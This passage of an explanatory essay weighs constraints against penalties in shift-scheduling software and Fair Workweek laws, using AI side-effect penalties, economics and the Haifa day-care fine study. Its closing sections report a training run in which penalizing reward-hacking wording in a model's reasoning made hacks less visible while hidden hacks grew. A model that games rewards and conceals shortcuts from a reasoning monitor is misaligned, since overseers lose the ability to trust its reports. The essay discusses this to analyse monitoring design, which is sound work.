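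Workers also rated decisions that coworkers made together as fairer than those the system made alone (4.84 versus 4.33). Uhde and colleagues report this difference as significant, but it falls just short of significance on a standard two-sided test. They recommend software that aims for equality overall and leaves specific conflicts to the people involved.

A schedule based on need requires private information. One nurse did not want to tell everyone why she needed to swap a shift. Another, a young nurse, resented colleagues saying she could easily work 12 or 13 days in a row because she had no other obligations. A scheduler that gave extra protection to parents could add to that resentment by shifting late changes to childless workers. Cashiers who depend on a manager for hours may also hesitate to say how a cancellation harms them.

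Software can also learn from complaints after a change. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, describe a method that learns a penalty from feedback, then reduces side effects as far as it can within a set allowance for extra cost, called slack. If the cheapest roster cost $10,000 and the slack were 2%, the software could choose a roster costing up to $10,200 to avoid the changes people disliked most. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that feedback can be expensive, biased or late. At the store, the feedback would also have to come from the cashiers, because a manager may never hear about the café shift.

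### Would it freeze a bad schedule?

A penalty on change can block improvements. Attainable utility preservation penalizes gains in an agent's abilities as well as losses, partly to remove any incentive for the agent to avoid being shut down. A scheduler using it might be less likely to train a cashier for the bakery, even though the training would give her more hours and the store more flexibility. In SafeLife, agents with a very large penalty stopped moving. A scheduler with a penalty that large might not replace someone who called in sick.

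Counting only losses makes this less of a problem, but the baseline can still protect an unfair arrangement. Suppose long-serving staff have all the weekday mornings and new hires close every weekend. If a new hire gets one of those mornings, the software would count the senior colleague's loss even if most people thought the change was fair. The formula with the minimum would not count the new hire's gain.

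The penalty would not cover unpaid on-call work either. If the published schedule has two people on call, they wait even if the scheduler does nothing, which costs them $40 each in the earlier example. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) argue that an agent doesn't cause the bad outcomes that would happen by default, so they are not its side effects. That is reasonable for a robot that finds a vase already falling, but in a store, the employer usually creates the default.

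Employers also have little reason to install most of these methods. The store chooses $\alpha_2$ and can restore the original objective by setting it to zero. Setting it to 1 costs the store $70 each time the software keeps a shift like the cashier's. Attainable utility preservation might appeal to employers more because it protects the store's own options.

A law or union contract could require the store to count workers' losses, but somebody would have to check the numbers. An inspector can check the records to see whether a store canceled a shift three hours before it started. The inspector would find it much harder to judge whether the software's estimate of the harm to the cashier was reasonable.

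## Do constraints or penalties protect people better?

A city that wants fewer late cancellations can forbid them or make employers pay for each one. Designers of scheduling software have the same choice. They can set a constraint that keeps a harm below a fixed limit, or add a penalty for the harm to the model's objective. In simple cases both lead to the same schedule, so the choice matters only when one of the conditions for that result fails.

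### When a penalty works as well as a limit

In the earlier example, a store leaves a share $v$ of its hours to be decided on the day. The employer gains $10v-2v^2$ from this flexibility, and the workers lose $12v^2$. If the city caps $v$ at 0.3, the employer would still like to go further, because extra flexibility at that point is worth 8.8 per unit of $v$.

Now suppose the city removes the cap and charges the employer 8.8 per unit of $v$. The employer maximizes

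$$10v-2v^2-8.8v,$$

which is highest at $v=0.3$, exactly where the cap would have stopped it. The 8.8 is the cap's **Lagrange multiplier**, the rate at which the employer's result would improve if the city loosened the cap slightly. It works as a price, because an employer that has to pay what the last bit of flexibility is worth has no reason to take more.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, state the general result. Let $f(x)$ be the cost of a plan and $g(x)$ the harm it does, and suppose the harm may not exceed a limit $\varepsilon$. Suppose also that both functions are convex, which means that their graphs curve upward like a bowl or run straight, and that there are no gaps between the available plans. If the limit has a multiplier $\lambda$, the best plan under the limit also minimizes

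$$f(x)+\lambda\,g(x).$$

However, the city has to set the right price. If it charged 8 instead of 8.8, which is 9% too low, the employer would choose a $v$ of 0.5, and the workers' loss would nearly triple, from 1.08 to 3.

The two rules also divide the money differently. Under the cap, the employer keeps its whole gain of 2.82 and the workers bear their loss of 1.08. Under the charge, the employer pays 2.64, and if that money goes to the workers, they end up 1.56 better off. A city that cares who pays can therefore prefer one rule to the other even when both lead to the same hours.

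### When no fixed penalty works

Ramirez and colleagues argue that designers of AI systems should use constraints for non-negotiable requirements. Their simplest example has a cost of $\cos(x)$ and a harm of $\sin(x)$, where $x$ ranges from 0 to $\pi/2$. As $x$ increases, the cost falls from 1 to 0 and the harm rises from 0 to 1. If the limit on harm is 0.5, the best choice is an $x$ of about 0.52, where the cost is 0.87.

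A designer who uses a penalty $c$ instead minimizes

$$\cos(x)+c\,\sin(x).$$

The graph of this function is an arch, so its lowest point is always at one end. The value is 1 at the left end and $c$ at the right. A penalty $c$ below 1 leads to the full harm, and a penalty above 1 leads to no harm at the highest possible cost. When $c$ is 1, the two ends tie. No value of $c$ gives 0.52, and setting $c$ to the limit's multiplier, about 0.58, leads to the full harm.

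Scheduling has a similar problem because software can't cancel a fraction of a shift. Suppose two cashiers are due to work on a slow evening. Canceling one shift saves the store $40 after accounting for lost sales. Canceling both saves $120 because the store can close a whole checkout area.

| Plan | Saving with no fee | Saving with a $50 fee per cancellation | Saving with a $70 fee per cancellation |
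|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel nobody | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Cancel one | $40 | −$10 | −$30 |
| Cancel both | $120 | $20 | −$20 |

With a limit of one cancellation per evening, the store cancels one shift. No flat cancellation fee produces that result, because the store cancels both shifts if the fee is below $60 and neither if it is above $60. The higher fee protects the cashiers but costs the store $40 more than the limit would.

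Charging a fee only for cancellations beyond the limit solves this. If the first cancellation is free and the second costs $100, canceling one saves $40 and canceling both saves only $20. Ramirez and colleagues criticize a fixed price on the whole quantity but exempt penalties of this kind, so their argument counts against flat fees more than against penalties in general.

The gap between options also matters less to a city than to the designer of one store's software. Thousands of stores save different amounts by canceling, so a higher fee leads a few more of them to stop, and total cancellations across the city fall fairly smoothly. But the flat fee can't guarantee a limit such as "at most one cancellation per evening" at any particular store.

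### Tuning and accountability

Finding a suitable penalty can take many attempts. In one test that Ramirez and colleagues describe, a neural network had to work with at least half of its parameters removed. Finding a penalty that achieved this without removing too many took seven full training runs, while a constrained method can do it in one.

In another test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. The researchers tried 20 penalties spread across six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or below, and the six largest overshot the target, pushing it to 75% or more. A constrained method reached the target at 15 of its 20 settings, with an accuracy of 84%, compared with 74% for the penalty that came closest. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might well find a penalty that works, so the test shows only that finding one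 can take a lot of searching.

The constrained method in these tests adjusts the penalty as it goes:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_t+\eta\,[\,g(x_t)-\varepsilon\,]\big)$$

The penalty $\lambda$ rises while the harm $g$ is above the limit $\varepsilon$ and falls, though never below zero, while the harm is below the limit. The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the penalty changes.

A city could copy this. Suppose it wants employers to cancel no more than 5% of shifts late. It could start with a premium of $20 and, each quarter, raise it by $5 for every percentage point above the target or lower it by $5 for every point below. If employers cancel 8% of shifts late, the next premium is $35. The city would not need to know employers' costs in advance, because the rate of late cancellations would show whether the premium was too low. Employers would find it harder to budget, though. The ten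 Fair Workweek laws instead set premiums as fixed amounts or fractions of pay.

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that penalties weaken accountability. People can check whether a result meets a limit, and anyone who loosens the limit has to do so openly. Lowering a penalty also loosens the requirement, but the change can pass for routine tuning. A language model that should never produce unsafe responses may then produce a few in exchange for being slightly more helpful, without anyone having stated that trade-off.

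Scheduling software gives employers the same way to weaken a protection without workers noticing. If an employer tells its staff that nobody will work more than one clopening a month, a worker can count hers to check. A worker who is told only that the software gives clopenings a weight of 40 out of 100 has no limit to compare her count with, and she may never learn that a manager later cut the weight to 10.

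This is the strongest part of the case for constraints in scheduling. The argument about tuning is weaker here because shift-scheduling programs already accept limits directly, and an employer can rerun the program in an hour or less, so a few failed attempts waste little time.

Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty suits a preference, or a quantity with no clear threshold, better than a constraint does. They also accept that even a well-chosen constraint can be hard to satisfy in training, because the adjusting penalty may swing back and forth instead of settling. This happens in their cosine example unless the designer adds damping, which brings more settings to tune. They further acknowledge that a system that meets a limit on its training data may break it on new data. Similarly, a roster that gives everyone ten hours' rest when the manager posts it may no longer do so once a colleague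 calls in sick.

Constraints can also rule out every schedule. If three of five cashiers are ill, there may be no roster that meets both the staffing target and the rest rule. The software must then be allowed to miss one of them, and a sensible designer would penalize understaffing rather than forbid it, so that the rest rule can stay a constraint.

### Caps and prices when costs are uncertain

Economists have debated a similar choice for decades, mostly about pollution. Pizer explains in *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* that a tax fixes the cost of the last unit of compliance but leaves the amount uncertain, while a quota fixes the amount but leaves the cost uncertain. If the government knew every cost, it could get the same result with either.

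Martin Weitzman worked out in 1974 which is better when the government doesn't know what compliance costs. Bourany (2023), in *Price vs Quantity*, presents his formula in lecture slides. The advantage of a price over a quantity limit is

$$\Delta=\frac{\sigma^2\,(B''+C'')}{2\,(C'')^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures the uncertainty about compliance costs. $C''$ is how quickly the cost of each further unit of protection rises. $B''$ is negative and describes how quickly the benefit of each further unit falls. If the benefit changes faster than the cost, $\Delta$ is negative and a limit is better.

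In the store example, suppose the employer's gain is equally likely to be $9v-2v^2$ or $11v-2v^2$, and the city doesn't know which. The best cap is still a $v$ of about 0.36. The best charge is about 8.57, and under it the employer chooses 0.11 if flexibility is worth less to it and 0.61 if flexibility is worth more. Because the workers' loss grows so quickly, the harm at 0.61 outweighs the charge's other benefits. Here $C''$ is 4, $B''$ is −24 and $\sigma^2$ is 1, so the formula gives −0.625, which is the difference between the two values in the table's top row.

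| How the workers' loss rises | Average joint value, best cap | Average joint value, best charge |
|---|---|---|
| Ever faster ($12v^2$) | 1.79 | 1.16 |
| At a constant rate ($8v$) | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The bottom row shows the opposite case, in which every unit of flexibility does the same harm. A charge of 8 makes the employer take exactly that harm into account. The employer then uses more flexibility when it is worth more and less when it is worth less, which a cap would not allow.

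No study has measured how steeply workers' losses rise as notice gets shorter, but the Shift Project's surveys offer a hint. A first week of notice was associated with less distress, with no further reduction for a second week. If notice causes this difference, harm rises steeply close to the shift and hardly at all earlier. By Weitzman's reasoning, a strict limit would then work best in the last few days before a shift, and a modest penalty would be enough for earlier changes.

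The comparison with climate policy supports the same conclusion. Hill (2024) writes in *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty* that economists tend to prefer a carbon tax to permits because climate change depends on the accumulated stock of emissions. An extra ton this year barely changes the harm done by the next one. A cashier's losses are more concentrated, since a second canceled shift in the same week may make her late with the rent.

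New York's fast-food premiums for cutting hours rise from $20 to $75 as the week approaches, which puts them between a flat penalty and a strict limit. A restaurant pays more when the harm is probably greater, but it can still cut hours on an unusually bad day.

Weitzman's rule requires more information than cities usually have. Hill points out that it assumes the government can assign probabilities to the possible costs and damages. A city council writing a scheduling law might not know whether a late change typically saves a restaurant $10 or $100, let alone how likely each figure is. The rule also treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone. If a city gave workers' losses extra weight, the harm curve would be steeper and the city would have a stronger reason to prefer a limit.

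### Should a city ban on-call shifts or put a price on them?

In the on-call example, the employer pays $510 for its best fixed schedule and $450 for the plan with two workers on call. Half pay for on-call time raises the cost of the second plan to $495. That is still less than the fixed schedule costs, so half pay doesn't end on-call work.

| Cost of staying available, per worker | Total cost with half pay | Total cost with a ban | Effect of the ban |
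|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $530 | $510 | Saves $20 |
| $20 | $490 | $510 | Loses $20 |

The totals combine the employer's and workers' costs, so the half pay cancels out. If staying available costs workers $40, the ban is better because on-call work saves the employer less than it costs the workers. If it costs them $20, the ban stops an arrangement that saves more than it costs. Half pay leaves on-call staffing in place in both cases, so it gives the right result only when staying available costs workers less than the employer saves.

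A payment matched to the worker's cost could give the right result in both cases. The employer pays an uncalled worker only on quiet shifts, which are half of all shifts, so the payment must be twice her cost to cover it on average. If her cost is $40, the right payment is $80, and the employer drops the on-call plan because it would cost $530. If her cost is $20, the right payment is $40, and the employer keeps the plan at $490. Half pay, or $45, is right only for a worker whose cost is $22.50.

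If the city considers $20 and $40 equally likely, a ban and half pay have the same average total cost, $510. The employer bears all of it under the ban but only $495 under half pay, where the two workers together lose an average of $15. A city that can't find out what availability costs might reasonably choose the ban because it leaves none of the cost to the workers.

A right to refuse could protect workers better than either constraints or penalties, at least in principle. With half pay, a worker would receive an average of $22.50 for staying available for an on-call shift. Someone who puts the burden of staying available at $20 would accept, and someone who puts it at $40 would decline, so workers would decide based on a burden they know and the city can't measure. This works only if refusing is safe, but most covered workers in the three-city survey who had refused extra or different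 hours reported a bad consequence.

All these figures still rest on the assumption that wages exactly compensate for hours worked. If workers gain from being called in, on-call shifts look better and a ban looks worse.

### Could a payment become a license?

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) found that fining parents for late pickups increased them, unlike the cases so far, in which a higher price always reduced the behavior. The study followed ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centers closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents were late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centers announced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for parents who came more than ten minutes late. They dropped the fine at the start of week 17. The other four centers never had a fine.

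| Average late pickups per center, per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pickups roughly doubled over the weeks when parents had to pay a fine for them and stayed high after the fine ended. All six centers had more late pickups during the fine than before it.

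Gneezy and Rustichini give two possible explanations and say they can't tell from their data which is right. Parents' contracts did not mention lateness, so parents may have feared that the center would eventually do something serious, such as expelling the child. A small fine would then have suggested that nothing worse would happen. Alternatively, parents may have felt that they should not take advantage of a teacher's kindness, until the fine turned her time into a service they could buy. The service was also cheap. Parents rarely came more than half an hour late, and a babysitter would have charged 7.5 to 10 shekels for that half hour.

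Gneezy and Rustichini repeated the study with the same fine, and in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005) they report that lateness rose again, and rose further after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families who were already late most often. The result has held up less well outside these centers. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described a similar situation to people in an online survey and found that a fine reduced how late they expected to be. People may misjudge what they would do, so the survey doesn't overturn the field results, but it does make it risky to assume that small fines generally backfire. Gneezy and Rustichini also expect a large enough fine to reduce lateness.

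A premium for late schedule changes might work in the same way. In Seattle, canceling a $90 shift on the day costs the employer $45 in half pay. A manager who hesitates to cancel because she knows the cashier needs the money may feel that the $45 is enough compensation. The risk is greatest where the premium is smaller than the saving, as it can be here, since the store avoids $90 in wages.

There are also good reasons to expect predictability pay to work differently from the day-care fine. Managers often cancelled or changed shifts before the laws, so guilt can't have been holding them back very much. Predictability pay also goes to the worker whose plans changed, while the day-care fine went to the owner rather than to the teacher who stayed late. Even if managers treat the pay as a license to change shifts, the worker is compensated.

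The five-law study found no sign of a large license effect, since its best estimate is that canceled shifts became less common. But its monthly yes-or-no question could have missed an increase in cancellations by managers who already canceled shifts.

Scheduling software cannot respond as the Haifa parents did. Suppose it chooses plan $x_1$ when the penalty is $c_1$ and plan $x_2$ when the penalty is a higher $c_2$. Each plan has the lowest total at its own penalty, so

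$$f(x_1)+c_1g(x_1)\le f(x_2)+c_1g(x_2)$$

$$f(x_2)+c_2g(x_2)\le f(x_1)+c_2g(x_1).$$

Adding these two lines and canceling the costs leaves

$$(c_2-c_1)\big(g(x_2)-g(x_1)\big)\le 0.$$

Since $c_2$ is larger than $c_1$, the harm $g(x_2)$ can't be larger than $g(x_1)$. An optimizer with a fixed objective has no sense of obligation that a penalty could replace, so raising the penalty on a harm never increases that harm. The risk that a penalty will be treated as permission to cause harm comes from the managers who edit the software's drafts and the executives who decide what it should count.

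### What the laws combine

Fair Workweek laws combine several forms of protection. In most places an employer can pay to miss the 14-day deadline, so in practice the deadline works as a price rather than a constraint. The rest rule gives workers a right they can waive for extra pay. New York's ban on canceling retail shifts within 72 hours of their start is close to a true constraint, but it depends on enforcement. An employer that looks only at cost will treat a ban it expects to get away with breaking as another uncertain charge. If the scheduling software cannot produce a schedule that breaks the ban, the ban works much more like the constraint in the formula.

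The evidence doesn't show whether constraints or penalties work better. Under the five laws, clopenings fell, while on-call shifts, for which most of these places require only extra pay, did not clearly fall. A right to refuse may protect people better than a premium, but managers can also plan around clopenings more easily, so the results would probably have differed even if the laws had treated both practices the same way.

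Comparisons between places have similar problems. New York bans late cancellations in shops and makes fast food employers pay for them, but the industries and the deadlines both differ. Cities also differ in how vigorously they enforce their laws. Half pay for unused on-call shifts went with very different results in Los Angeles and elsewhere, so something besides the form of protection must matter a great deal, perhaps enforcement, timing or the quality of the surveys.

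A cleaner test would change only the form of the rule, from a penalty to a constraint. A city could replace its premium for same-day cancellations with a ban and compare its restaurants with those in a city that kept the premium. It could also phase in the ban for randomly chosen groups of restaurants. Either design would need payroll records as well as surveys, because a premium can help workers without stopping any cancellations.

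Until someone runs such a test, the case for mixing constraints and penalties depends mainly on theory. A strict limit makes the most sense for a practice that does severe harm, has a threshold people can check, and rarely saves an employer much. Clopenings fit that description fairly well, but some workers want them, which is a reason to let workers waive the limit. A penalty makes more sense when the value of flexibility varies widely from day to day. Same-day changes are the hardest case because they probably do the most harm but are sometimes worth the most to the employer.

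### Safety limits for language models

Developers of language models face a similar choice when they want a model to be both helpful and safe. With a fixed penalty, a model can offset the penalty for an unsafe response by being more helpful. Ramirez and colleagues cite Safe RLHF, a training method that Dai and colleagues published in 2024, as an example of using a constraint instead. Safe RLHF scores helpfulness and harm separately, sets a threshold for harm, and adjusts a multiplier during training, much like the city that raises its premium until cancellations reach the target. Its successors also combine thresholds and multipliers.

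The threshold makes the safety requirement explicit, but its protection depends on what it measures. Safe RLHF limits the average harm score across responses. If scores above zero count as harmful and the average must not exceed zero, a model can meet the limit with nine responses at −1 and one seriously harmful response at +5, because the average is −0.4. A scheduler limited to an average of one late cancellation per worker could likewise cancel ten shifts for one person and none for the other nine. Applying the limit to each person or prompt would prevent this but make the problem harder to solve.

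Neither a constraint nor a penalty helps if the measure misses part of the harm. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example involving reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts also reached the reasoning the model writes while working toward an answer.

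In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes figures showing that hacking-related wording in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent over the run, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

Suppose hacks rose by 26%, as the signs of them did. For every 100 hacks at the start, 89 would have appeared in the reasoning and 11 would not. By the end there would be 126 hacks, of which about 80 would appear in the reasoning and 46 would not. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would see a modest improvement, while hidden hacks had roughly quadrupled.

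In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, hacking-related wording stayed about level. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in wording, but weaker evidence that it caused the rise in hacking, which could have happened as training went on even without the penalty.

The Google result fits the inequality for optimizers. Raising a penalty reduces what the penalty measures, in this case certain kinds of wording, but guarantees nothing about the rest. A constraint would have had the same flaw, because a model could have fully obeyed an outright ban on the wording by hacking without mentioning it.

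Premiums for late changes have a similar weakness because they apply only to changes that the records attribute to the employer. Suppose a city waives the premium when a worker volunteers to go home. Openly cancelling a shift costs a restaurant $75, while persuading a server to "volunteer" takes $10 worth of a manager's time. The restaurant's records would then show fewer cancellations and more volunteers, but servers would lose just as many hours. Training adjusts a model's parameters, whereas a manager understands what she is doing, but in both cases the penalty makes the record less informative about the harm.

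Keeping the penalty away from the reasoning, as in Google's other run, leaves the reasoning more useful for detecting shortcuts. A city could similarly survey workers anonymously and never fine an employer over an individual answer. Employers would then have little reason to pressure workers about their answers, and the city could compare the surveys with the official records to see whether the cancellations had stopped or were only being recorded as something else.
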